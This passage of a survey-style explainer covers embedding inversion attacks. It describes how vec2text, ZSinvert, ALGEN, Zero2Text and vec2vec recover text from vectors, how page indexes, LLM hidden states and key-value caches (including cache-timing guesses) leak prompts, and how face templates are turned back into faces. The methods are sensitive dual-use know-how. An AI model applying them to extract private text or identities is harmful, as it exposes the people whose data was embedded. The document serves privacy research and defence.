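| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

These lower numbers are best read as the results of a modest attack, not as progress in protecting text since 2023. GTR-base has not changed, yet exact recovery of Wikipedia passages from its embeddings was 92.0% in 2023 and 9.0% here. Elaasar and Lopes ran at most five rounds of correction and did not use beam search, which had more than doubled exact recovery from GTR-base in the original tests. Their inverters were also trained on longer texts from a different source.

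Elaasar and Lopes warn against treating the table as a ranking of encoders by privacy. They trained each inverter once and calculated no confidence intervals, and a different attack might order the encoders differently. The most exposed encoder also has the longest vectors, with 1,536 numbers, but the three encoders differ in too many other ways to conclude that vector length is the cause.

The high recovery rate for health prompts does not mean that medical text in general is easier to recover. The prompts are not patient records, and many follow stock patterns, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, which an inverter can complete more easily than unfamiliar text. Rewording the instructions lowered exact recovery by three to six points for every encoder, which also suggests that familiar phrasing helps, but Elaasar and Lopes caution that they did not isolate the cause.

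A small organization could carry out this attack. Training the inverter for OpenAI's encoder took about 62 hours on five workstation graphics cards, and training inverters for all three encoders took about 773 GPU-hours in total. Once trained, an inverter took about four seconds to recover a text on one card. An attacker could also reuse an inverter against many victims, because one trained for a commercial encoder should work on vectors from any customer who uses that encoder.

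### Inverting without querying the encoder

An attacker using vec2text has to keep querying the encoder during the attack. The provider might notice thousands of nearly identical requests, or limit how many a customer can make. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes an inverter that needs the encoder only before the attack, to produce its training pairs.

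This inverter starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over eight passes. In each pass it predicts a token for every position at once, so a word near the end can influence one near the beginning. The stolen vector guides the predictions by adjusting the scale and offset of the signals in every layer. In one variant, after each pass the inverter erases the 5% of tokens it predicted with the lowest confidence and predicts them again. Xiao trained a separate inverter for each of three recent open encoders, using two million texts cut to 32 tokens.

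So far the method is much weaker than vec2text. Its best rate of exact recovery was 13.1%. According to the revised paper, the 81.3% token accuracy in Xiao's online summary was measured on the training data and may not carry over to new texts. In a test with one sentence in ten languages, the reconstructions' average cosine similarity to the original was at most 0.72, depending on the encoder, while vec2text typically reaches 0.99.

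Xiao attributes the gap to missing feedback, since the inverter gets no signal about whether its output has the right embedding. Morris and colleagues' experiment removing the feedback from vec2text supports this. Xiao suggests that an attacker could train an imitation of the encoder and use it to correct the output, which would restore some feedback without alerting the provider.

Xiao also tested how much text a language model could guess without seeing the embedding, which Elaasar and Lopes did not. A fluent model may get some words right because some sentences are more likely than others, but in Xiao's test only 2.1% of the tokens were correct. Guessing might do better on stock phrases such as those in the health prompts, though it could hardly reproduce nearly half of 800 prompts exactly, so most of that information must have come from the vectors.

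### What exact match misses

Exact match often understates the harm. By this measure, the third guess about Nabo Gass is a failure because of one comma. Vec2text recovered only 26% of the clinical notes exactly, but an attacker would have learned 89% of the names in them. Even a misspelled name can identify someone. In one note that was not recovered exactly, "Rhona Arntson" became "Rhona Arpson", and the reconstruction still mentioned that an infant remained intubated.

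Looser measures can overstate how much text was recovered. Song and Raghunathan's method reached a token F1 of 51 on the Wikipedia passages, but Li and colleagues had shown that such attacks find mostly function words. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in context. In Elaasar and Lopes's tests, it was above 87 out of 100 for all prose, including texts where exact recovery was below 10%. A reconstruction can stay on topic but lose important details. In one of their examples, a question about early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults came back as a question about the disease's symptoms and treatment.

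Counting recovered names, as Morris and colleagues did with the clinical notes, measures the actual harm more closely. Elaasar and Lopes did not count names, numbers or other sensitive details, so their results don't show how much a thief would learn from the inexact reconstructions.

A low success rate is also less reassuring because the attacker can usually tell which reconstructions worked. They can re-embed each output and compare it with the stolen vector. Morris and colleagues found very few reconstructions with a high cosine similarity that differed greatly from the original text. An attacker who can recover only 8% of a database exactly can therefore identify most of that 8%.

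### Why short texts are most exposed

Exact match falls with length partly because longer texts have more tokens to get wrong, even if accuracy per token stays the same. If an inverter got each token right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would reproduce 38% of 32-token texts without a mistake but only 8% of 81-token texts.

But inverters also recover individual words less accurately in longer texts. Token F1 fell from 96 on the 32-token web passages to 84 on the 81-token ones. On datasets the inverter had not trained on, BLEU was 95.5 for the Quora questions and between 14.5 and 25.8 for collections averaging about 125 tokens or more. Some of this difference comes from subject matter, since many of the longer texts were scientific papers or news articles with rarer words.

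The vector's fixed size is a likely reason for the rest. An encoder returns the same number of values for a five-word question as for a full page. If it averages over tokens, each token in a 128-token text contributes a quarter as much as in a 32-token text. Correcting one wrong word then changes the guess's embedding less, which gives the corrector a weaker signal.

Most companies that build document search embed longer passages than these, often hundreds of tokens. Morris and colleagues recovered more than half of the tokens in 128-token texts but tested nothing longer, so the attack's limits on longer passages are unknown. Word-for-word recovery is already practical for search queries, chat messages, titles and single database fields such as a name or a diagnosis. A law firm that keeps vectors of its lawyers' search queries may expose those queries more fully than the much longer documents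 the lawyers were searching for.

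## Recovering text with few examples or no access to the encoder

Vec2text needs the victim's encoder both to train the inverter and to correct each guess. Since 2025, researchers have found ways to do without the trained inverter, the large set of pairs of texts and vectors, and finally the encoder itself, though the recovered text has become less exact. An unusual or secret encoder may therefore not be enough to protect a company's vectors.

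### Searching with a language model

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduced ZSinvert, which queries the victim's encoder but doesn't need an inverter trained for that encoder. An ordinary language model writes the text one token at a time. At each step, it proposes the 30 most likely next tokens for each of 30 unfinished texts. The attacker embeds all 900 results and keeps the 30 whose vectors are most similar to the stolen one. The language model limits the search to plausible sentences, and the similarity scores steer it toward the original text.

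The first search prompts the model with "tell me a story", since the attacker knows nothing about the text yet. The next search prompts the model for a sentence similar to the first result, and again keeps whatever brings the vector closer to the target.

Texts with similar vectors can have different words, so a second language model, the correction model, predicts the original text from the candidates found so far. Its prediction becomes the starting point for another search. Nine rounds of search and correction took 90 seconds per text on one graphics card. The correction model doesn't take the stolen vector as input, so the same one can be used with any encoder. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs in ten minutes on candidates for 400 web passages, all embedded with an encoder called Contriever.

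On 32-token web passages, the correction model raised token F1 for two encoders it had not trained on, from 32 to 54 for GTR-base and from 23 to 50 for an encoder based on the language model Qwen. One passage gave the cost of removing a 45-foot tree as around $450, and the reconstruction included both numbers but structured the sentence differently. For Contriever, F1 stayed between 48 and 53 for texts of 16 to 128 tokens, so this approximate recovery may weaken less with length than vec2text's exact recovery does.

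Zhang and colleagues summarize their results as an F1 above 50 and a cosine similarity above 0.90, but these figures mostly come from different stages. Correction raises F1 and lowers similarity, and only one of the four encoders exceeded both thresholds at once. ZSinvert needs far fewer queries than vec2text, as the paper claims, only if the attacker wants just a few texts. With the published settings, one search for a 32-token text embeds about 28,000 candidates, and nine rounds embed about 250,000. Inverting about 20 texts therefore takes about five million queries, as many as training vec2text.

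The researchers also tested the attack on emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose correspondence became public. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each reconstruction leaked "any information about the original email", and it classified 82% to 92% of them as leaks, depending on the encoder. This test is lenient, because a reconstruction can pass by getting only the topic right.

### Translating vectors with known pairs

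*ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) assumes that the attacker has a few texts together with their vectors. The attacker uses these pairs to translate the stolen vectors into the space of an encoder they control, and does not query the original encoder during the attack.

Most of the preparation does not involve the victim. The attacker picks an encoder and trains a decoder to turn its vectors back into text, which took Chen and colleagues 150,000 public texts and three hours on one graphics card. The attacker then embeds the leaked texts with this encoder, so that each has two vectors: e_V from the victim's encoder and e_A from the attacker's. The translation is a matrix W that brings e_V W as close as possible to e_A, minimizing

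Σ ‖e_A − e_V W‖²

over all the pairs. This is ordinary least squares. If the rows of E_V and E_A are the two sets of vectors, the solution is

W = (E_VᵀE_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A.

When there are fewer pairs than numbers in a vector, this inverse does not exist, and a standard substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives the smallest W that fits. To recover text from a stolen vector, the attacker multiplies the vector by W and passes the result to the decoder.

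Chen and colleagues measured success with Rouge-L, which scores two texts out of 100 by the longest series of words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed. With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored between 38 and 46 on six encoders, including about 41 on two of OpenAI's. Vec2text, trained on the same 1,000 pairs, scored below 18. The decoder reached only 54 on the attacker's own vectors, so it accounts for much of the remaining error. Names were harder to recover, with an F1 for named entities between 20 and 24.

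Thirty pairs were enough for a Rouge-L above 20. Chen and colleagues also claim partial success with a single pair, but it scored only about 10, barely above the 7 they got from random vectors. This is because a matrix fitted to one pair maps every stolen vector onto the same line, the one through the known text's vector, so the decoder should write much the same thing whatever the victim's text was.

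The pairs also have to resemble the target. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gave ALGEN 1,000 pairs from one general web collection and tested it on two other collections. ALGEN scored 14 to 16 Rouge-L on web search passages and no better on biomedical articles, and it recovered hardly any two-word sequences.

### Fitting the translation during the attack

Zero2Text avoids this problem by collecting pairs from its own candidates as it reconstructs the text, and these candidates get steadily closer to the target. It needs no leaked pairs, but it must query the victim's encoder.

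A small language model proposes up to 1,000 varied next tokens. The attacker embeds the resulting texts with a local encoder, which requires no queries, and uses a matrix W to estimate what vectors the victim's encoder would return. Here W translates from the attacker's space into the victim's. Only the most promising candidates go to the real encoder, and fewer of them at each step. The attacker adds the returned vectors to the pairs collected so far and refits the matrix:

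W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹ EᵀẼ,

where E contains the local vectors, Ẽ the victim's vectors for the same texts, and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large entries in W. The penalty keeps the solution stable when there are few pairs. The attacker then ranks all the candidates by the language model's own score and their estimated similarity to the stolen vector, giving similarity more weight as the matrix's predictions improve. The ten best go on to the next step.

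Zero2Text had a Rouge-L of 26 when recovering both web passages and biomedical articles from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small embeddings, compared with 14 for ALGEN. A different local encoder raised its score on web passages to 29. Zero2Text used about 2,180 queries per text, but many were only a few words long, so together they contained a sixth as many tokens as vec2text's queries. In one example, it recovered the name of BACnet, a building automation protocol, but added a claim about the protocol's popularity that was not in the original.

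Kim and colleagues report large improvements over vec2text, but they trained vec2text on only 1,000 pairs. An attacker who can make millions of queries is still better off with vec2text, which Elaasar and Lopes used to recover some short texts exactly from the same OpenAI encoder's embeddings.

### Translating without pairs or queries

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers a thief who has a set of vectors but no matching texts, no access to the encoder that produced them and no idea which encoder it was. The thief knows only that the vectors represent, say, English text. The paper's method, vec2vec, learns to translate the stolen vectors into the space of an encoder the thief does have by comparing them with that encoder's vectors for unrelated texts.

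One small network per encoder converts its vectors to a common format, a shared network processes them, and another small network per encoder converts them back. Training combines several goals:

- **Adversarial losses.** Other networks, called discriminators, try to tell translated vectors from real ones in the target space, and the translator learns to fool them. This makes the translated collection as a whole look right, but a text about tax law could still land where a recipe belongs.
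- **Cycle consistency.** Translating a vector into the other space and back should return the original. A related loss requires the same of a vector that enters the common format and returns to its own space.
- **Preservation of distances.** Vectors should keep their similarities to one another, so that two close texts remain close after translation.

Jha and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out either of the last two goals on one pair of encoders. In each case, the share of correctly matched texts fell from 91% to zero.

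They trained each translator on a million 64-token texts per encoder, with no texts shared between the two encoders, from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. To test it, they translated a text's vector and checked whether the nearest vector in the target space belonged to the same text. The table covers the 14 combinations in which the two encoders are based on different pretrained language models. In the other six, both encoders are based on BERT. Even without translation, the nearest vector in those six was the correct match at least 99% of the time on the Wikipedia collection, so success there is poor evidence for the method.

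| Texts | Candidates | Correct match | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 82–100% | 0.74–0.87 |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% | 0.67–0.85 |
| Hospital records | 8,192 | 1–60% | 0.66–0.85 |

The paper's introduction gives a maximum similarity of 0.96, but the highest value in its main results is 0.92, for two BERT encoders. Cosine similarity can also be misleading, as the hospital records show. Translations from GTR-base to the E5 encoder had an average similarity of 0.82 to the correct vector, yet the correct vector was the nearest one for only 1% of them. Medical records are presumably so alike that a small error is enough to mistake one for another.

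To infer attributes, Jha and colleagues embedded the names of the possible answers with the attacker's own encoder and picked those closest to the translated vector. For the same 14 combinations, this gave a correct topic, out of 19, for 24% to 37% of the tweets. The true vectors gave 24% to 34%, so translation did not lower accuracy here. For the hospital records, they made ten guesses from 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if any guess was right. The success rate was 9% to 36%, compared with 76% to 100% for the true vectors and 3% to 20% for untranslated ones. Translating between BERT encoders made these guesses less accurate than leaving the vectors untranslated.

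They also ran ZSinvert on translated vectors from 50 Enron emails and 50 tweets. For the best combinations of encoders, the reconstructions leaked some information about 80% of the emails and 67% of the tweets, as judged using GPT-4o. One email sent a list of trades to someone named John, and its reconstruction mentioned future transactions and "John G". Another reconstruction correctly identified an expense report. None of the published examples comes close to the original wording.

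### How many vectors a thief needs

With 10,000 vectors from the unknown encoder, vec2vec matched 1% of texts correctly. It matched 81% with 50,000 vectors and 92% with a million. A small law firm's index might therefore be too small for this attack, but a large company's would not be.

Training is also unreliable. When Jha and colleagues trained the translator for two unrelated encoders from 15 random starting points, only three reached 80% accuracy within the allotted time. They kept the best of several runs, but a real thief would have no correct matches to check against and would have to choose a run some other way. A full run took one to seven days on a graphics card. Vec2vec performed worst with CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, where accuracy ranged from 0% to 72% depending on the other encoder and the direction of translation.

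A simpler method, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), removes much of this difficulty. It groups each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters and matches the clusters by how similar they are to one another. If cluster A is close to B but far from C in one space, the method looks for three clusters with the same pattern in the other space. It derives approximate pairs from the matched clusters, uses them to compute a linear map, and then refines the map. The method used about 26,000 vectors per encoder and ran in less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. It matched 96% to 100% of texts in all 20 combinations of the same encoders. Dar did not try to recover any text.

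Both methods were trained on two sets of vectors whose texts came from the same collection, an advantage that a thief may lack. Someone who steals a law firm's vectors would have to guess what the documents are about and find similar ones. The tests on tweets and hospital records do not show how much this matters, because the translator used in them had already learned from both encoders' vectors for Wikipedia text. The thief would not have such vectors from the secret encoder.

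### Whether encoders share a geometry

Translation without paired examples can work only if different encoders arrange texts in similar ways. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even across images and text. Jha and colleagues proposed a stronger version, that models with the same objective and type of data converge so closely that one can learn to translate between them without pairs.

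Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the evidence for convergence is a measurement error. Some common similarity scores rise with the length of the vectors, even for unrelated models. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favors larger models because they have more layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which items corresponded in the two models, recomputed the scores, and counted only the agreement above this chance level. The apparent convergence in overall geometry then largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were neighbors, but not on the distances between them.

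*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison confuses whether models agree locally or globally with whether they agree on relations or on distances. The paper links all the items in each model into one network with the smallest possible total link length, then counts the links that two models share. This measure of global structure also rose with model size after the same correction, but the trend was weaker when the link lengths also had to agree.

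Both studies compare vision models with language models, which is harder than comparing two text encoders, so neither refutes vec2vec. But they suggest why it recovers topics better than wording. Finding the right match among 8,192 texts requires only roughly correct relations, while reproducing a sentence requires an almost exact vector. Dar's results fit this explanation. The translated vectors were usually closest to the right text, but their average cosine similarity to it was only 0.49 to 0.71 (after subtracting the average vector, which lowers the figure).

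Geometry alone is not always enough to align two models' vectors. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, looked for the rotation that best fits one model's vectors onto another's. When the two models were identical networks trained on simple image datasets, this worked almost as well as using known pairs of vectors. For CLIP and for word vectors in different languages, they often still needed some known pairs.

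### What a secret encoder protects

The table compares the attacks. The scores come from different tests and measures, so they do not give a strict ranking.

| Attack | Queries to the encoder | Known pairs | What it recovers | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Millions for training, up to 3,200 per text | None beyond those from queries | Often the exact wording of short texts | Up to 92% of 32-token passages exact |
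| ZSinvert | About 250,000 per text | None | A loose paraphrase | Token F1 of 50–60 |
| Zero2Text | About 2,200 per text | None | A loose paraphrase | Rouge-L of 19–26 on web passages |
| ALGEN | None | About 1,000 | A loose paraphrase | Rouge-L of 38–46 with similar pairs, 14–16 with others |
| vec2vec, then ZSinvert | None to the victim's encoder | None, but about 50,000 stolen vectors | The topic and some names | GPT-4o found leaks in up to 80% of emails |

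Most companies use an open or commercial encoder, which an attacker can query too. They can only hide which one they use, and an attacker may still find out. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, identified a search system's encoder from a list of 13 by looking only at which documents it returned. They ran the same questions through every encoder on the list and compared the results. When the system returned three documents, 1,249 of the 7,433 computer-written questions were each enough to rule out every wrong encoder. Random strings of letters worked too. The method works only if the attacker has a copy of the searchable documents and the list includes the right encoder.

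An encoder that the company trained itself and that nobody else can query offers some protection. No published attack has recovered exact wording without either queries or known pairs, and in Jha and colleagues' tests, diagnoses were much harder to guess from translated vectors than from the true ones. But secrecy did not protect the topics of tweets at all. The protection is also easy to lose, since a leak of 1,000 texts with their vectors makes ALGEN possible. It may also shrink as translation improves, and mini-vec2vec already matches texts more reliably than the method whose output Jha and colleagues inverted.

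## Page indexes and cached language-model states

The text attacks described so far start from one vector per passage. Some systems keep many vectors per input, one for every patch of a page image or every token of a prompt. The extra vectors make search more accurate or text generation faster, but they also give an attacker much more data.

### Redrawing a page from its index

Visual document search works on pictures of pages instead of extracted text. The encoder divides a page into small squares, for instance 32 by 32 pixels, and returns one vector per square, about a thousand in all. These vectors form the page's index. To score a page against a query, the search engine finds the best-matching patch for each query vector and adds up the similarities:

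S(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ qᵢ·dⱼ,

where the qᵢ are the query's vectors and the dⱼ are the page's.

Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, tested whether an attacker who steals only the index can reconstruct the page. The attacker can download public encoders and train on public documents, but doesn't know the page's shape or which encoder produced the index.

The attacker first identifies the encoder. The length and number of the vectors rule out most candidates. The attacker then runs 2,000 public pages through each remaining encoder and picks the one whose vectors lie closest to the stolen ones. In the test, this method picked the right encoder from 13 candidates for all 26,000 single-page indexes.

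The attacker next works out the page's shape. The encoder lists patches row by row, so 1,200 vectors could mean 40 rows of 30 or 30 rows of 40. A patch usually resembles the one directly below it, which comes one row width later in the list. The attacker therefore tries each possible width and picks the one that makes vectors that far apart most similar. This gave the right shape for 99.2% of pages.

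An image generator then turns random noise into a page in 50 steps, guided by the vector for each position. It picks one of the letters that a vector leaves possible, so the text is sharp but sometimes wrong. A network trained to predict the page directly would average over all of those letters and blur them. Liu, Zhang and Xiao trained the generator on about 683,000 public pages in a day on one graphics card.

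They tested it on 2,000 pages that included textbooks, company filings and industrial manuals. Text-recognition software found 47% of the original words in the redrawn pages and 45% of the sensitive tokens, defined as numbers, acronyms and capitalized words, including ordinary words at the start of a sentence. In part of one statistical table, 59 of 60 numbers were right, and the other read 53 instead of 58. A thief would have trouble spotting such an error, though Liu, Zhang and Xiao suggest drawing a page several times and trusting only what the versions share.

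They also used each redrawn page as a search query. The search ranked the source page first among 19,252 pages 98.4% of the time, and 97.7% when a different encoder did the ranking. This measures how faithful the redrawn pages are rather than showing a separate attack, since a thief can check the store for a known document without redrawing anything.

### Shuffling and pooling the patches

Liu, Zhang and Xiao tried two simple protections. Shuffling stores a page's vectors in random order, which doesn't affect search because the scoring formula ignores order. Pooling merges similar vectors into averages, leaving a third or a ninth as many. The table gives percentages. Documents of the same kind share many words, so the last row shows what an attacker would get by simply returning the most similar public page.

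| Stored index | Words recovered | Sensitive tokens recovered | Source page ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 47.4 | 45.0 | 98.4 |
| Shuffled | 8.4 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Shuffled, then order restored | 23.1 | 21.2 | 93.5 |
| Pooled to a third | 7.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Pooled to a ninth | 8.1 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Most similar public page | 23.4 | 14.6 | 19.9 |

Shuffling fails because the encoder computes each vector in the context of the whole page, which leaves traces of the patch's position. The researchers trained a small network on public pages, in under an hour, to predict each vector's row and column. Its average error of 1.8 rows and 4.5 columns was small enough to identify nearly every source page, but many lines of text ended up at the wrong height. The share of words recovered was no higher than for the most similar public page, but the share of sensitive tokens recovered was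 higher.

Pooling held up against these attacks and lowered search quality by an average of only 0.8% or 2.2%, depending on how many vectors were merged. Pooled vectors still reveal something about their source page, whose median rank with the milder pooling was 496, compared with about 9,600 by chance. Liu, Zhang and Xiao did not try to work out where pooled vectors came from, which is harder because each one averages several patches. Shuffling had looked just as safe until they trained the position network, and they describe the attacks' failure against pooling as a limit of their methods, not as evidence of safety.

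The 47% figure also depends on the encoder. For a second encoder, the attack ranked the source page first 70.2% of the time but recovered only 7.9% of the words. Restoring a shuffled order raised the share of pages ranked first to only 11.2%. Less training data for the second encoder's generator doesn't explain the gap, because a generator for the first encoder, trained on the same smaller collections, recovered 55.5% of the words. The second encoder processes pages at a lower resolution, which may be part of the reason.

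### What a language model keeps while it writes

A language model that generates text also computes many vectors per input. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, a vector computed from that token and the ones before it. The model derives two more vectors, a key and a value, from each hidden state. The key determines how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and the value is the information passed to those later tokens. The key-value cache stores the keys and values so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole prompt for every new token.

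Other parties can obtain these vectors in several ways. In model partitioning, one computer sends hidden states to the next. Outside auditors may inspect hidden states for signs of false or unsafe answers. Cloud services move caches, which often take up gigabytes, between machines and into ordinary storage. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shadow in the Cache* that services usually leave caches unencrypted for speed. In their unoptimized test, encrypting a cache took 88% as long as computing it.

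### Why hidden states lose almost nothing

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state. Their theorem covers the usual design of text-generating models and concerns the last token's final hidden state, r(s; θ), for a prompt s and model parameters θ. For any two prompts s and s′, consider the squared distance

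h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The model combines only very smooth operations, so h is a real-analytic function of the parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one choice of parameters for which h is not zero, so it is not zero everywhere. Random starting parameters therefore have zero probability of making the two prompts collide. Finally, they show that gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot map a region that has volume into a set that has none, so training doesn't create collisions either.

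The researchers also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no collisions. But the theorem assumes exact arithmetic. In practice, numbers are stored with limited precision, so some texts must share a vector once they are long enough, as with search embeddings. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, this becomes unavoidable at about 3,900 tokens. Even if every prompt has its own vector, an attacker still needs a practical way to recover the prompt from it.

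SIPIT, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues propose, requires the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in one layer. The first token's hidden state depends only on that token, so the attacker tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the observed vector. The attacker then finds each later token in the same way, using the tokens already recovered. Recovering a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of size V takes at most T × V trials, instead of the Vᵀ needed to try every possible prompt. The attacker uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

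SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from two larger models with weights rounded to four bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. Recovering a prompt exactly from the last vector alone remains an open problem. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an inverter that reconstructs an approximate prompt from a single hidden state of 2,048 numbers, much as other inverters do from a search embedding.

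### Recovering prompts from hidden states and caches

Longer prompts are vulnerable too. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng et al., 2025) recovered a 4,112-token medical consultation from the hidden states of a middle layer of Llama 3, with a token F1 of 87. The attacker has the model's weights and adjusts a set of made-up input vectors until they produce the observed hidden states, then looks up the nearest real tokens. An attacker without the weights can instead train an inverter if they can obtain hidden states for their own texts. The inverter reached an F1 of 82 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. None of the four defenses tested, including rounding and added noise, stopped the inverter without making the model much less useful.

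For key-value caches, Luo and colleagues assume that the attacker has both the cache and the model's weights, as a cloud provider might. Their main attack resembles SIPIT. The attacker computes cache entries for candidate tokens, starting with those the model considers most likely, and accepts a candidate whose entry is unusually close to the stolen one. The attack needs the cache of only one layer. On 1,000 real chatbot conversations, it scored between 36 and 84 Rouge-L across five models and three layers. It scored at least 97 when the attacker could also observe the caches of known prompts and use them to set the acceptance threshold more precisely.

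The attacker needs weights close to those of the target model. Luo and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned model using the weights of the public model it was based on. Even with the better threshold, Rouge-L was 87 for the first layer, 12 for a middle layer and 48 for the last, so their claim that the attack is highly effective against fine-tuned models holds only for some layers. Attacking Llama 2 with the weights of LLaMA, which was trained separately, recovered almost nothing.

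A simpler attack loads the whole stolen cache into the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content". The attack scored between 29 and 69 Rouge-L on models whose weights the attacker had.

An ordinary customer may be able to learn part of another customer's prompt without obtaining the vectors. Some services reuse cached entries when a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, even another customer's. As *CachePrune* (2026) explains, the attacker sends a guess and checks whether the answer comes back faster than usual or the service handles the request sooner. Either result indicates a match, and the attacker can then extend the guess. *KeyPooling* (2026) applies this kind of recovery to a relay service, which forwards customers' requests to a model whose weights are secret.

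Luo and colleagues consider such guessing impractical because common software reuses cache entries only in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker must guess all 16 at once. This objection is strong for unpredictable text but weaker for a standard form in which only the diagnosis varies. A service can prevent the attack by never sharing caches between customers, but it then loses much of the speed and memory savings from sharing.

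### Guessing race from a summarizer's vectors

Some systems export only one vector per prompt. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies such vectors from a Llama model that summarizes hospital stays. A hospital might keep these vectors for search or monitoring and let staff who aren't allowed to read the notes use them. The paper compares the last prompt token's hidden state, taken just before the model starts writing, with the average hidden state of all the prompt tokens.

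Classifiers trained on 20,000 examples, divided equally among five groups, and tested on another 2,500 predicted the patient's recorded race correctly about 23% of the time from the last token's vector and about 32% from the average vector. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The prompts did not include the race field from the patient's record, and telling the model to stay neutral about demographics made little difference.

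Much of this may be fundamental leakage. A text classifier guessed race correctly 29.8% of the time from the doctors' own summaries, which are the correct answers to the task. The comparison is rough because the classifiers were different kinds.

As a defense, Liu, Qu and colleagues fine-tuned the summarizer with gradient reversal applied to the last token's vector. At the best checkpoint, chosen on separate data, classifiers predicted race from this vector with 20.3% to 20.6% accuracy, statistically no better than chance. Summary quality was almost unchanged. But after 800 more training steps, classifiers could predict race from the vector about as well as they could with a model fine-tuned without the defense. They could also still predict race from the average of the token vectors about as well as before, and applying the defense directly to that average only reduced accuracy to 31%.

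### How much pooling protects

Combining many vectors into one makes exact wording harder to recover. Attackers recovered 20-token prompts perfectly and a prompt of over 4,000 tokens almost perfectly from per-token states, but vec2text reproduced only 8% of 81-token passages from single embeddings. Part of this difference comes from access, since most attacks on hidden states and caches use the model's weights, while vec2text only queries the encoder.

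Pooling is much less reliable at hiding attributes. Race was easier to predict from an average of up to 1,024 hidden states than from the last token's state alone. A clue that recurs throughout a hospital note can survive averaging even if the individual words do not. Liu, Qu and colleagues did not attack the full set of hidden states, so their results don't show how much information the averaging removed.

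Some newer language models do their own pooling in some of their layers, where they replace the growing cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that they update with every token. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this state leaks private information in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, using invented conversations and synthetic authors. An attacker given a small, noisy sample of the numbers could still infer private facts from earlier in a conversation after the conversation had moved on to public topics.

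## Faces and personal traits recovered from face templates

A face recognition system stores an embedding, called a template, for each person it should recognize. Its encoder is trained to give photos of the same person nearby vectors and photos of different people distant ones. When someone uses a passport gate, the system computes a new vector and accepts the person if the vector's similarity to the stored one passes a threshold. A stricter threshold lets in fewer strangers but rejects more people who should be accepted. Researchers therefore fix the false-accept rate, the share of strangers who get through, and report how many pairs of photos of the same person match.

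Face templates are meant to encode identity, whereas Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier revealed it unintentionally. The person's sex, age and ethnicity, and the pose and appearance in the photo, are irrelevant to the task. Operators often keep templates instead of photos to comply with privacy rules. *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) cites a Chinese regulation, in force since June 2025, that generally forbids organizations from storing raw face images without separate consent.

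### Turning a template into a face

Recent attacks use image generators that can already draw realistic faces, so the attacker only has to steer the generator toward the right one.

One way to recover a face from a stolen template is to search for a face with a similar embedding. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes DiffMI, in which the attacker generates faces from 1,000 random inputs, embeds them with the victim's encoder, and picks the three closest to the template. The attacker then adjusts the inputs for those three faces up to 100 times, each time to make the face's embedding more similar to the template. Like vec2text, DiffMI relies on feedback from the encoder, but it also needs the encoder's parameters to compute the adjustments.

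The other way is to train an adapter, a small network that converts stolen templates into a form the generator accepts. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, used a generator that draws a portrait from the embedding of one open face encoder. They ran about 63,000 public photos through both that encoder and the victim's, then trained a three-layer network to convert the victim's vector for each photo into the open encoder's. The attacker needs only query access to the victim's encoder. After training, drawing a face from a stolen template takes about three seconds.

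Han and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 CelebA-HQ photos of celebrities who were not in the training data. They submitted the generated faces to four other recognition systems, with thresholds set to a false-accept rate of 1%. For templates from IRSE50, a standard encoder, the four systems accepted 99%, 94%, 66% and 76% of the faces. Without the adapter, they accepted 3% to 11%. The researchers also attacked four encoders that obscure the photo before computing a template. The average success rate was 68% for one of them and 83% to 84% for the others, so three of the four gave no more protection than IRSE50.

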